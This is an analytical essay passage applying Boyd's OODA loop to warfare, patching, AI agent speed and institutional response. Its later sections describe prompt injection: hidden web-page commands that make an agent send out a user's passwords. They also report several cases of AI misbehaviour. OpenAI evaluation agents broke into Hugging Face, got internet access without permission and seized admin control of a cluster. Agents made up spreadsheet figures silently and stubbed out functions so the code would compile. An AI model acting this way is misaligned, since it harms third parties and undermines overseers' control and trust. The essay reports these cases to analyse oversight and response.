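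Two related papers add a third group. In *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020), Blue works through the third group's leaders and Red through its more numerous lower ranks, and under some conditions Blue stays ahead of Red's decisions. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) finds that the assumed feedback from decision-making to competition changes how much each of the other parameters matters. These models show that a lead, cohesion and ambition can conflict. The hierarchy and the random network are deliberately oversimplified, so the results can't predict how much a real army would gain from deciding faster.

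### What Boyd claimed about speed

Boyd's followers and critics disagree about whether he thought the faster side wins. In *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards writes that Boyd never claimed that going through any loop faster gave a decisive advantage. Hankins (2018), a historian who taught at the US Air Force's staff college, writes that Boyd believed whoever can complete the cycle faster will always win.

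Boyd's slides can be quoted to support either an emphasis on speed or the view that speed is not enough by itself. Early in *Patterns of Conflict*, he called for a "faster tempo or rhythm." He was blunter in an older briefing on air combat, from which *Slightly East of New* reproduces a chart, writing, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Later in *Patterns of Conflict*, however, he explained operating inside an opponent's loop as acting more inconspicuously, more quickly and with more irregularity. Elsewhere in the same briefing, he listed variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative as the qualities that let people shape and adapt to change.

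Richards's reading therefore fits the briefings as a whole better, although a listener who remembered only the opening could fairly have reached Hankins's. INFORMS's *Agility wins* (2010), by the analyst Douglas Samuelson, also calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification, and adds that Boyd knew making bad decisions quickly was no advantage.

Hankins made a different criticism in his later book, *Flying Camelot* (2021). He argued that the OODA loop is so vague that its defenders and critics can each see what they want in it. He thought the idea was neither unique nor especially profound, though not wrong.

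Some of the defences support this charge. Richards writes that anyone who produces confusion, panic and paralysis in an opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws the loop. On that definition, the claim that getting inside the loop produces confusion can't be false, because confusion counts as proof of getting inside. Measuring loop time with a clock avoids this problem and makes the claim about speed easier to refute, since the side with the shorter loop can then lose.

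### When the slower side won

In *Speed versus Quickness*, Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, describes how a faster loop can work against the side that has it. He imagines two adversaries, A and B, where B has the faster loop. A spends months convincing B that an attack will come at one place and then strikes at another. B responds at once and moves quickly in the wrong direction. By the time B discovers the mistake, its speed has taken it further from where it needs to be.

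Spinney's model for this was the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton and faked its radio traffic to persuade the Germans that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. They were reading German codes, so they could check whether the Germans believed the story and adjust it. The German command held back its armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead, although German units in the field had faster loops than the Allied units they fought.

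The case is good evidence that a side with slower tactical loops can win. But the effect of the deception can't be separated from that of Allied aircraft, which, as Spinney notes, also slowed German movement. Six months later the Germans surprised the Allies in the Ardennes. They had organised the attack over secure land lines, and the Allies had come to depend on intercepted messages.

Spinney concludes that A had the "quicker" loop because it controlled the pace and shape of events. His use of "quicker" is ambiguous, since B was faster by the clock and lost. It is clearer to say that A had better information and had distorted B's, and that these advantages outweighed B's speed.

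Slow preparation can also make a fast attack possible. The website that published Spinney's note describes the Soviet invasion of Manchuria in August 1945. The Soviet Union spent three months moving forces some 6,000 miles from Europe, while Japanese commanders expected no attack before the spring of 1946. The fighting was over in 11 days, but that figure leaves out most of what made the speed possible.

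Delay can be useful even without a surprise attack. Richards reports that insurgents often slow operations to create better conditions for later action. Spinney quotes a North Vietnamese saying that the Americans might control the clocks, "but we control the time." An occupying army may respond to each ambush within minutes and still lose if its government can't keep it there for ten years.

In other contests, such as business and politics, confusing the opponent doesn't decide the outcome, because customers or voters choose the winner. A phone maker that releases three models while its rival releases one may confuse the rival, but it gains nothing if customers prefer the rival's phone. Richards warns that tricks that work in war may be irrelevant to customers or voters, or may offend them.

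### The F-86 and the MiG-15

The Korean air war was the best-known evidence for Boyd's idea, but historians have since undermined that evidence. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* traces how the claim that F-86s shot down 10 MiG-15s for every loss passed from one book to the next. Boyd gave the ratio as 11 to 1 in 1977. The ratio puzzled him because the MiG could climb and accelerate better, and he didn't think better American training explained so large a gap. So he credited the F-86's clear canopy and powered controls.

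The puzzle shrinks with the ratio. Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, and Thomas Cleaver all arrived at lower figures in their histories:

| Estimate | MiG-15s destroyed per F-86 lost |
|---|---|
| Traditional figure | 10 |
| Werrell | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all opponents | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson, two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all other opponents | 9.1 |
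| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The estimates differ partly because a "kill" is hard to verify. Cleaver found that by 1952 the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof even when nobody had seen the enemy aircraft crash or the pilot eject. It also did not count a damaged F-86 as a combat loss if the aircraft got back to base, even if it never flew again. Both practices raised the kill ratio.

Dildy and Thompson's breakdown poses a problem for Boyd's explanation. American pilots flew F-86s against MiG-15s in both groups, but their kill ratio was more than six times higher against the less experienced units. Pilot skill can explain that difference, but the canopy and controls can't. A defender of Boyd could answer that skill is part of orientation and that skilled pilots have shorter loops, but the kill ratio can't confirm this because it doesn't measure how long pilots took to respond.

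Robinson lists several other causes that had little to do with fast cycles:

- At very high speeds the MiG-15 could flip into a dangerous spin. Some American pilots probably took the credit for aircraft that had gone out of control.
- F-86 pilots waited above enemy airfields and attacked aircraft that were taking off or landing. According to the Russian historian Igor Seidov, two Soviet divisions suffered almost half of their MiG losses this way between January and August 1952.
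- The Soviet Union replaced whole units at once, so inexperienced pilots arrived without veterans to teach them.
- To keep their part in the war secret, Soviet pilots could not chase damaged F-86s out to sea. This reduced American losses.

Attacking an aircraft as it takes off denies its pilot time to respond, an advantage Boyd would have recognised. But the attacker gains this advantage by choosing the moment, and does not need to make a series of decisions faster than the pilot.

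Boyd's experience gave him little reason to doubt the official figure. He arrived in March 1953, four months before the Korean War ended, and flew 29 missions when F-86s were more numerous and Soviet pilots were avoiding combat. James Jabara, an American F-86 ace, had told a British audience a year earlier that the two sides were losing jets at a ratio of about one to one.

When a critic questioned the Korean data in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the loop had come from his work on the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes. If so, the lower ratio doesn't disprove the theory, but it removes the most persuasive example. Robinson relied on the 10-to-1 figure in his critical book about Boyd, *The Blind Strategist* (2021), and credits Hankins with correcting him.

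Richards cites 2004 research by Stephen Biddle, which found that since 1900 the larger force has won about 60% of battles and the more technologically advanced force about half. Something besides size and equipment must often matter, but these figures don't show that it is loop time.

### The race to exploit or repair software flaws

In software security, attackers and defenders can start their loops from the same event. When a software maker discloses a flaw and releases a patch to fix it, attackers start working out how to exploit the flaw, while organisations that use the software start testing and installing the patch.

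Suppose attackers first exploit a flaw 5 days after its disclosure. A company that patches its server on day 15 leaves it exposed to attack for 10 days, and one that patches on day 10 leaves it exposed for 5. A company that patches on day 4 has fixed the flaw before the first attack. As with the gun crew, a modest gain in speed can be worth far more when it lets one side act before the other.

Comparing typical times can make the defender look safer than it is. If the company has 1,000 servers and patches 950 of them by day 4, its median time is shorter than the attackers', but the attackers still have 50 targets. Rushing is also risky, because a faulty patch may crash the server it was meant to protect. If attackers find the flaw before the software maker does, they may exploit it before a patch exists, and fast patching can then only limit the damage.

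The two times are also difficult to measure fairly:

- **Flaws that nobody exploits.** If attackers exploit 20 of 1,000 flaws, with a median time of 5 days, that median describes only the 20. It doesn't mean that a typical flaw comes under attack in 5 days.
- **Attacks that nobody notices.** The recorded date is that of the first attack someone detected, and the first real attack may have come earlier.
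- **Servers that nobody patches.** Suppose a company patches 60 of 100 servers, with a median of 20 days, and leaves the other 40 open. The median for all 100 is the day it patched the fiftieth server, which may be much later than day 20.
- **Flaws that are too recent.** In October, a flaw disclosed in September can't yet have taken 60 days to attract an attack. The newest flaws therefore contribute only short times, and attackers may seem to be speeding up when they aren't.

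An analyst can correct for the last problem by including only flaws disclosed at least 60 days ago and measuring the share that attackers exploited within 60 days of disclosure. Every flaw then has the same amount of time to attract an attack, so a rise in the share can't come from some flaws having had less time than others.

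## How long AI systems take to complete a loop

An AI agent runs several loops at once, one inside another. The shortest lasts a fraction of a second and the longest lasts months, so the speed of AI depends on which loop is being measured.

The innermost loop produces text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by processing its context, which is all the text and images it currently has, including the tokens it has just written. Writing a token has no effect outside the agent, so the time per token is a decision interval rather than a loop time.

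The shortest loop that reaches the outside world is a step, in which the agent receives the result of its last action, writes some tokens and sends a new action to a tool. A task takes from a few steps to hundreds. The longest loop is training a new model, in which developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a context.

### Current times for each loop

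In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. They ran 56 combinations of model and settings on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of short desktop tasks. They timed each attempt from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached a limit. The averages include failed attempts.

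OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a low reasoning setting, took an average of 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. It used about six steps per task, each lasting about 15 seconds. About 2 seconds of each step were spent carrying out the action and returning a new screenshot. In the remaining time, the model produced about 20 tokens a second. That rate includes time spent waiting for the model's servers, so the model generates text faster than this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took a similar time, 86 seconds, but used 14 steps of about 6 seconds each, and scored 87.6%. On a harder set of longer tasks, Astra on a high reasoning setting took 51 steps and about 15 minutes, and scored 75%.

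| Loop | Approximate time | What it can change in the agent's orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a token | 0.05 seconds | Adds a fragment of the agent's own reasoning to its context |
| One step with a tool | 6 to 15 seconds | Adds a new observation to its context |
| A whole desktop task | 90 seconds to 15 minutes | Can leave notes for later tasks |
| Training a new model | Weeks to months | Changes the weights |

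The task times cover the whole task, whereas loop time ends at the first effect. The difference may not matter when an agent has one document to fix, because nobody benefits until the document is correct.

An agent's orientation comes partly from its context and partly from its weights. The context changes at every step, so an agent can correct a wrong idea within seconds of reading an error message. When the task ends, that correction is lost unless someone saves it in a file that the agent reads next time. In most systems, the weights change only when developers train the model again. An agent may therefore repeat the same mistake in thousands of tasks, even if it corrects the mistake during many of them.

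One of Aggarwal's experiments exposed such a habit. The usual software for these agents waits two seconds after each action before taking a screenshot. The researchers built a version that returned the screenshot within about 30 milliseconds. This cut the desktop's share of the time per task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, excluding pauses that the agent requested, but the mean task time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds over five runs at each speed. The screenshots now arrived before the programs had responded. After opening a "Save As" window, Astra received a screenshot that did not yet show the window, and it took 5.8 seconds to request another. A pause of a tenth of a second would have been enough, but the models had not been trained at that speed. The researchers did not change the agent's instructions, and telling it to pause might have recovered some of the lost time.

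### What makes a task slow

In 2025, AI agents spent most of each loop on calls to the model. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) profiled two leading agents of the day on 39 OSWorld tasks. One of the agents, Agent S2, spent 53% of its time planning and 34% reflecting on its last action. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions together accounted for about 3%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model the whole history of the task at every step. Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create one restricted user account.

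With Astra in 2026, the desktop accounts for about 14% of the task time. By Amdahl's law, even an instantaneous model would finish these tasks only about seven times faster. The two studies used different agents and software, but a larger share for the desktop makes sense, since a fixed two-second wait takes up more of the total time as the model gets faster.

Reducing the number of steps can save more time than speeding up each one. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium, it wrote more than twice as many tokens per task. But its mean task time fell from 492 to 268 seconds, and its score rose from 34% to 58%. On low, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, and each task took 56 model calls instead of 33. More reasoning doesn't always help.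 The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on both settings but took twice as long on medium.

An agent can also save steps by sending several actions at once. Astra, on its highest setting, took 127 seconds per task when it could do this and 183 seconds when it had to send actions one at a time, with the same score. Sending several actions saves time because the agent checks the screen less often, but if the first click opens the wrong window, the agent still carries out the remaining actions.

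### When the situation does not wait

On most OSWorld tasks, the desktop stays the same while the model reasons, so a slow agent loses only time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous and notes that developers conventionally train models to reason in them. In a real-time environment, the state changes while the agent reasons. If the agent takes 15 seconds to respond to a screen, its action applies to the screen as it is 15 seconds later, which the agent hasn't seen.

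Agents can do better in these conditions by giving up some quality for speed. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this tradeoff in the fighting game *Street Fighter* and in high-frequency trading. Their method raised the win rate by up to 80% and the daily trading yield by up to 26.52%. The best balance of speed and quality differed between the two tasks.

An agent can also run a quick process and a slow one at the same time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tested agents in three games, *Freeway*, *Snake* and *Overcooked*, which continue while the model reasons. Reactive agents had a small, fixed amount of computation for each response, while planning agents could reason at length. A third design, AgileThinker, did both and beat the other two as the games became harder and faster. Its reactive part resembles Boyd's implicit guidance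 and control because it lets the agent keep acting while the slower part works out a better picture of the situation.

*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) measures the trade-off between speed and accuracy by tracking whether a system's current decision is right as new text arrives. When time didn't count, a fast system called Jev was 37.5 percentage points less accurate than Astra set to low effort. When time did count, Jev scored 9 points higher than Astra, whose decisions were more often out of date. Two other models, Terra and Luna, were tested with their reasoning stage removed. Terra responded 0.77 seconds sooner and stayed accurate, and its timed score rose to 55.5%. Luna responded 1.13 seconds sooner, but its untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 points and its timed score fell to 30.9%.

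### Agents and people timed on the same work

In 2025 desktop agents were much slower than people. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They estimate that a beginner could do this in under 30 seconds, so the agent would have taken at least 24 times as long. They also worked out by hand the fewest steps a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Of the 16 agents they tested, the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

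The newest agents may have closed this gap. Their average of about 90 seconds is close to the "couple of minutes" that Abhyankar and colleagues thought an expert might need for such a task, and their scores of about 90% exceed the 72.4% usually given as the human reference. But the agents' average was measured, whereas the expert time is a guess about a different selection of tasks. *cua-speedrun* compares agents only with one another, so it can't show how much faster or slower they are than people.

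Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed both people and AI agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task they hired three qualified freelancers, 48 people in all, who could use any tools they liked. Four agents attempted all 16 tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands.

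On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. The paper's introduction gives a range of "88.3–96.6% faster", but the higher figure compares numbers of actions, not time, and an agent can enter a whole file in one action. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands versions cost $0.94 and $2.39.

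But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the people's. Some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports it was given, so it searched the web and used different files.

The ratio of 8.5 covers only the tasks the agent completed successfully, which are probably the easier ones, and it leaves out the time needed to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent 7, checking the agent's work takes a person 10 minutes, and the agent fails on half the tasks. If a person redoes the failed tasks from scratch, the average time per task is 7 + 10 + 30 = 47 minutes, and the speed ratio falls from 8.5 to about 1.3.

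Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to check and debug the results. The slowdown figure comes from only about three people, since about a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI and three quarters of those used it only for particular steps. The freelancers also chose their own methods, and Wang and colleagues suggest that less skilled workers may be more likely to hand over the whole task.

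Manus had failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find its way through the folders. In another trial, a person collected the files first, and Manus completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone. The agents in this study ran on models that are now old, so today's agents would probably fail less often, but the comparison still needs to include checking time.

### Two figures that do not measure pace

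METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes their time horizons. It gives these in the hours a skilled person would need for a task, not the hours the model takes, though people sometimes quote them as if they were the model's speed.

Anthropic has reported that a program ran 52 times faster after the company's model modified it. This figure does not measure how long the model took to make the changes.

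### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. He started on 3 May 2026 and merged the result into Bun's main code 11 days later, on 14 May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which is about 33 times as long. Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

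He set up about 50 workflows. In each, one copy of the model did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, another applied the corrections, and the cycle repeated. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once and wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of that code worked yet.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. (It gives the number of errors as 1,600, while Sumner gives 16,000.) Testing took longer. In the first full test run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were still failing. Everything passed on Linux a day and a half after that, and Windows was the last platform to pass.

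Parallel work can account for most of the time saved, and perhaps all of it. If 64 copies had run for the full 11 days, they would have used about 16,900 hours, while three engineers working 2,000 hours each would use 6,000. On those figures, a copy achieved less per hour than an engineer, and the project finished early because so many copies worked at once and continued through the night. The total hours would be equal if an average of about 23 copies had been running. The actual average could have been higher or lower, because Sumner describes 64 as the peak in one place and as the number running for 11 days in another, and his log includes hours with only one or two saved changes. The comparison also depends on his guess about the engineers.

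Short loops mattered where the work had to happen in order. The code could not compile before the agents had written it, and the tests could not run before it compiled, so extra copies couldn't have moved the last stage to the first day. Within each stage, a copy could try a repair and learn from the compiler or a test whether it had worked. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they still worked after the translation because they are written in neither the old language nor the new one. Between 8 and 14 May, a test run began on the project's servers about once an hour on average. A faster model doesn't shorten such a run, and human engineers would have waited just as long for the results.

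Sumner, the supervising engineer, ran his own loop, observing the copies' work and changing their instructions when problems appeared. Before the main run, he spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate each pattern in the code, and saved the conclusions as a guide for every copy to read. He then tried the method on three files. About two minutes into the first attempt at all 1,448, copies began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved changes. He had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, while trying to get the code to compile, copies replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewers, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

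In both cases, a few lines of text changed the orientation of dozens of copies within hours, without any new training. But a person had to notice each problem first, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and adjusting the workflows.

The translation passed every test on all six platforms, and nobody removed or skipped any. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The 11 days end at the merge, before most users had the new version. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code first included it on 17 June, 45 days after the start, and Bun's next release was still in preview when Sumner published his account on 8 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that the new version is in use but doesn't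 show how well it works.

Translating code suits agents unusually well because the old program defines the right answer and tests can check it automatically. An agent drafting a policy or investigating an outbreak has no similar way to detect a mistake within an hour.

### Observations that an opponent can write

Sumner's agents worked on code from a source he trusted, but many agents read web pages, emails and documents that anyone could have written. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Barath Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that relying on such material undermines the usual case for a faster loop.

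Their argument starts from how language models handle text. A model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same context, and nothing in its design reliably marks which text has authority. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a page, and the agent may obey it. This is called prompt injection. Suppose an agent looking for a hotel opens a page with a hidden instruction to send the user's saved passwords to a certain address. The agent can read the page accurately and still do what the attacker wants.

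The attacker is then inside the agent's loop more literally than Boyd meant, because he supplies what the agent observes and doesn't have to act faster than it does. Schneier and Raghavan find similar vulnerabilities at the other stages. Attackers can plant text in a model's training data and exploit it years later, or write a misleading description of a tool so that the agent misuses it. A planted command can also remain in the agent's context and affect later steps.

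They also argue that speed makes this worse, since a faster loop leaves less time to verify inputs. They sum up the choice as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and capable agent cannot check its inputs, a capable agent that checks everything is slow, and an agent that is both fast and secure must have limited abilities.

The essay's strongest claim is the one about observations. It follows from how current models process text, and it matches the German response to the Normandy deception, where units with quick loops acted on a false picture. The contrast with Boyd's pilots is less convincing. The essay describes radar returns as bound by physics, but it also mentions stealth and jamming, and Boyd put deception near the centre of his theory. People have always acted on reports that an enemy could fake. The new problem with AI agents is that copies share the same weights, so a text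 that fools one copy may fool them all.

How much human checks slow an AI agent depends on how many of its actions need one. If an agent works through a task in six steps of 15 seconds, the task takes 90 seconds. A 30-second check of every step raises that to 270 seconds, while a single check of the payment at the end raises it to 120. That single check can still catch a payment to the wrong account, whatever text misled the agent. But it is hard to know which actions are harmless enough to leave unchecked. For example, an agent can leak a password just by opening a web address that contains it.

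A fast agent could also spend the time it saves on checking. If a person needs ten minutes for the same task, the agent can spend more than eight minutes checking its work and still finish first. This works only if a reliable check exists. The Schneier on Security essay argues that AI can't provide one, because the checking model would have the same weakness as the model it checks. Sumner's reviewers did catch real bugs, but nobody had written the code to deceive them.

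Schneier and Raghavan present their three-way choice as a principle and report no experiment that tests it. A reader of the essay objected that a system can be more reliable than its parts, since shops, hospitals and governments work fairly well despite consisting of unreliable people. The objection holds if the parts fail at different times. If two independent checks each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But two copies of the same model may miss the same attacks, in which case the second check adds delay but little safety.

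## How long institutions take to complete a loop

A person can approve one of an agent's payments in 30 seconds. When an organisation has to respond to something an agent has done, the work passes between many people and waits for each of them. An institution can therefore take months to respond even when its staff are quick and competent.

### Where the time goes

In an institution, observation involves both detection and reporting, and different people often do them. A technician on the night shift may notice a fault at once, but nothing happens until someone who can respond hears about it. The report may sit in a shared inbox or go to the wrong department. If the event happens outside the institution, staff may learn of it only when another organisation chooses to tell them.

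Orientation takes longer than it would for one person because several people must agree on what happened, and each may have only part of the evidence. They also have to classify the event, which determines the procedure they follow and how far up the hierarchy they report it. If a duty officer rates a serious event as minor, her superiors may not learn of it for weeks.

A single official can decide small matters, but larger ones need a board, a minister or a vote, and waiting for that decision may take longer than all the earlier stages of the loop combined. Staff can also lose time finding out who has the authority to decide.

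Action begins when the people who must carry out the decision receive it. They may first need to hire staff, sign contracts or give notice. Legislators often add a further delay by having a new law take effect months or years after the vote.

### From an hour to 20 months at one agency

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, has had widely varying loop times. On 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center, it ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land. In 2019 it took three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China's regulator grounded the model the day after the Ethiopian crash.

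The FAA did not let the model fly again until November 2020, 20 months after the Ethiopian crash. A month later, the US Congress changed the law on how the agency certifies aircraft. One regulator had first responded to the crash in a day and another in three days, while Congress took 21 months.

Even within one institution, the loop time depends on the response expected of it. The FAA could move quickly on September 11, 2001, because its controllers were already talking to the pilots and no one had to understand the whole attack to order planes to land. Lifting the 737 MAX grounding took longer because Boeing had to redesign software and the FAA had to test it.

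### Delay that serves a purpose

The FAA said it took three days to ground the 737 MAX because it was waiting for evidence. It acted once satellite tracking and findings from the crash site pointed to a similarity with the Indonesian accident. No 737 MAX crashed during the wait, but that doesn't prove waiting was right, since the aircraft still had the fault and the agency may have been lucky.

A delay is useful if what happens during it could improve the decision or give people better reason to accept it. Investigators may find evidence that changes the decision. Consultation can bring in facts that officials lack, and an appeal lets someone correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. A public debate and a vote can give the losing side a reason to obey the result. A delay has no such use when a report is just sitting unread over a weekend.

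Even a useful delay can go on too long. If a regulator allows 12 weeks for comments and learns nothing new after the fourth, the last eight mostly just delay the decision. A delay may also suit one response but not another. A regulator needs strong evidence to ban an aircraft permanently, but much less to ground it for a day, because it can reverse the grounding if the suspicion is wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

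Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this. OpenAI timed many of the events to the minute in its technical report on the incident, so an outsider can reconstruct most of its loop. The times below are in UTC.

| OpenAI's task | From | To | Time taken |
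|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the activity (observation) | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Monitoring software raises an alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Investigate and begin to respond (orientation, decision and action) | The alert | Staff begin stopping the evaluation runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Connect the activity with Hugging Face | The alert | 20 July | About a day |
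| Tell the public | The alert | 21 July | About 2 days |
| Finish shutting down the models involved | The first stoppages | 29 July | About 10 days |

OpenAI took about 8 days and 13 hours to complete its loop, and observation took up 97% of that time. According to OpenAI's list of events, containment began on the evening of 19 July (morning in California), when staff stopped runs. Its summary dates the "initial containment measures" to 20 July, when staff took the broader steps of blocking the evaluation completely and cutting the research systems' connections to the outside.

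By then the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had been over for six days, and OpenAI had done nothing to end it. Hugging Face had a shorter loop than OpenAI. It ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held evidence about the break-in that the other needed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody there connected it to the break-in. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during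 its own response and had come across one of OpenAI's servers in its investigation.

The five and a half hours after the alert make up less than 3% of the loop, but they include every action by the agents that OpenAI lists for 19 July. Some of those actions gave the agents administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers). The first of the listed actions came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. If staff had stopped the runs within 30 minutes of the alert, they would have shortened the whole loop by only about 2.5%, but they might have prevented all of them.

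#### Earlier warnings

The loop could also be timed from an earlier point, because OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July, about 40 days later, did not know about the messages or what they meant. On 11 July, by contrast, the agents took 26 minutes to pass what they had obtained from Hugging Face to other agents.

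On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. They had observed, oriented and decided, but they misjudged the activity, so a faster loop would only have led them to the same mistake sooner.

Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt version of the affected service running about five and a half hours later. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents again had internet access that OpenAI had not intended. If a response is complete only when the fix holds, this one was not complete after five and a half hours. Measured from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI took 22 days to begin stopping the runs.

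OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight makes them look clearer than they were, since a large research company may receive many false alarms. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it received in those weeks, so outsiders can't tell how hard it would have been to pick out the important ones.

#### When the pause began

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training on 18 August, but the pause had begun earlier. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described several separate restrictions:

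- Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later let some of this work resume under new controls.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and on 18 August it had not yet started.

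OpenAI did not give a starting date for the two-week pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts it in late July, so the pause had probably ended by the time the public heard of it. Separately, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved in the attack on 25 July, six days after the alert. The 38 days between the attack and the announcement measure how long OpenAI took to tell people about the pause, not how long it took to start one.

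OpenAI also set new targets for its own loop. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding worrying activity. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity, so uncertainty or disagreement now leads to a pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

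#### What outsiders can check

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a post about the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the response on 19 July. The published response times therefore come from OpenAI, although it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

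Hugging Face also took two weeks after its first notice to settle the details of the attack. It published that notice on 16 July, while it was still assessing the effect on customers. It added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected its description of a third party's role on 30 July, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The first notice was incomplete but still useful, because customers could start checking their own accounts without waiting for the details.

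According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since argued for a narrow first investigation that could give the public basic facts before a full one is finished. A full investigation would justifiably take longer because it would need far more, including complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and reproduce what they did.

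### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI contacted a public chatbot during a task it was supposed to do without internet access. An automatic safety switch failed to end the run, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The corresponding time in July was 5 hours and 34 minutes, about 2.2 times as long.

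The comparison makes the second response look somewhat better than it was, because stopping one training run is simpler than working out which of many evaluations is causing trouble. The delay was also five times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI had set a month earlier for ruling out a false alarm. OpenAI hasn't said whether the 30-minute rule covers this kind of alert.

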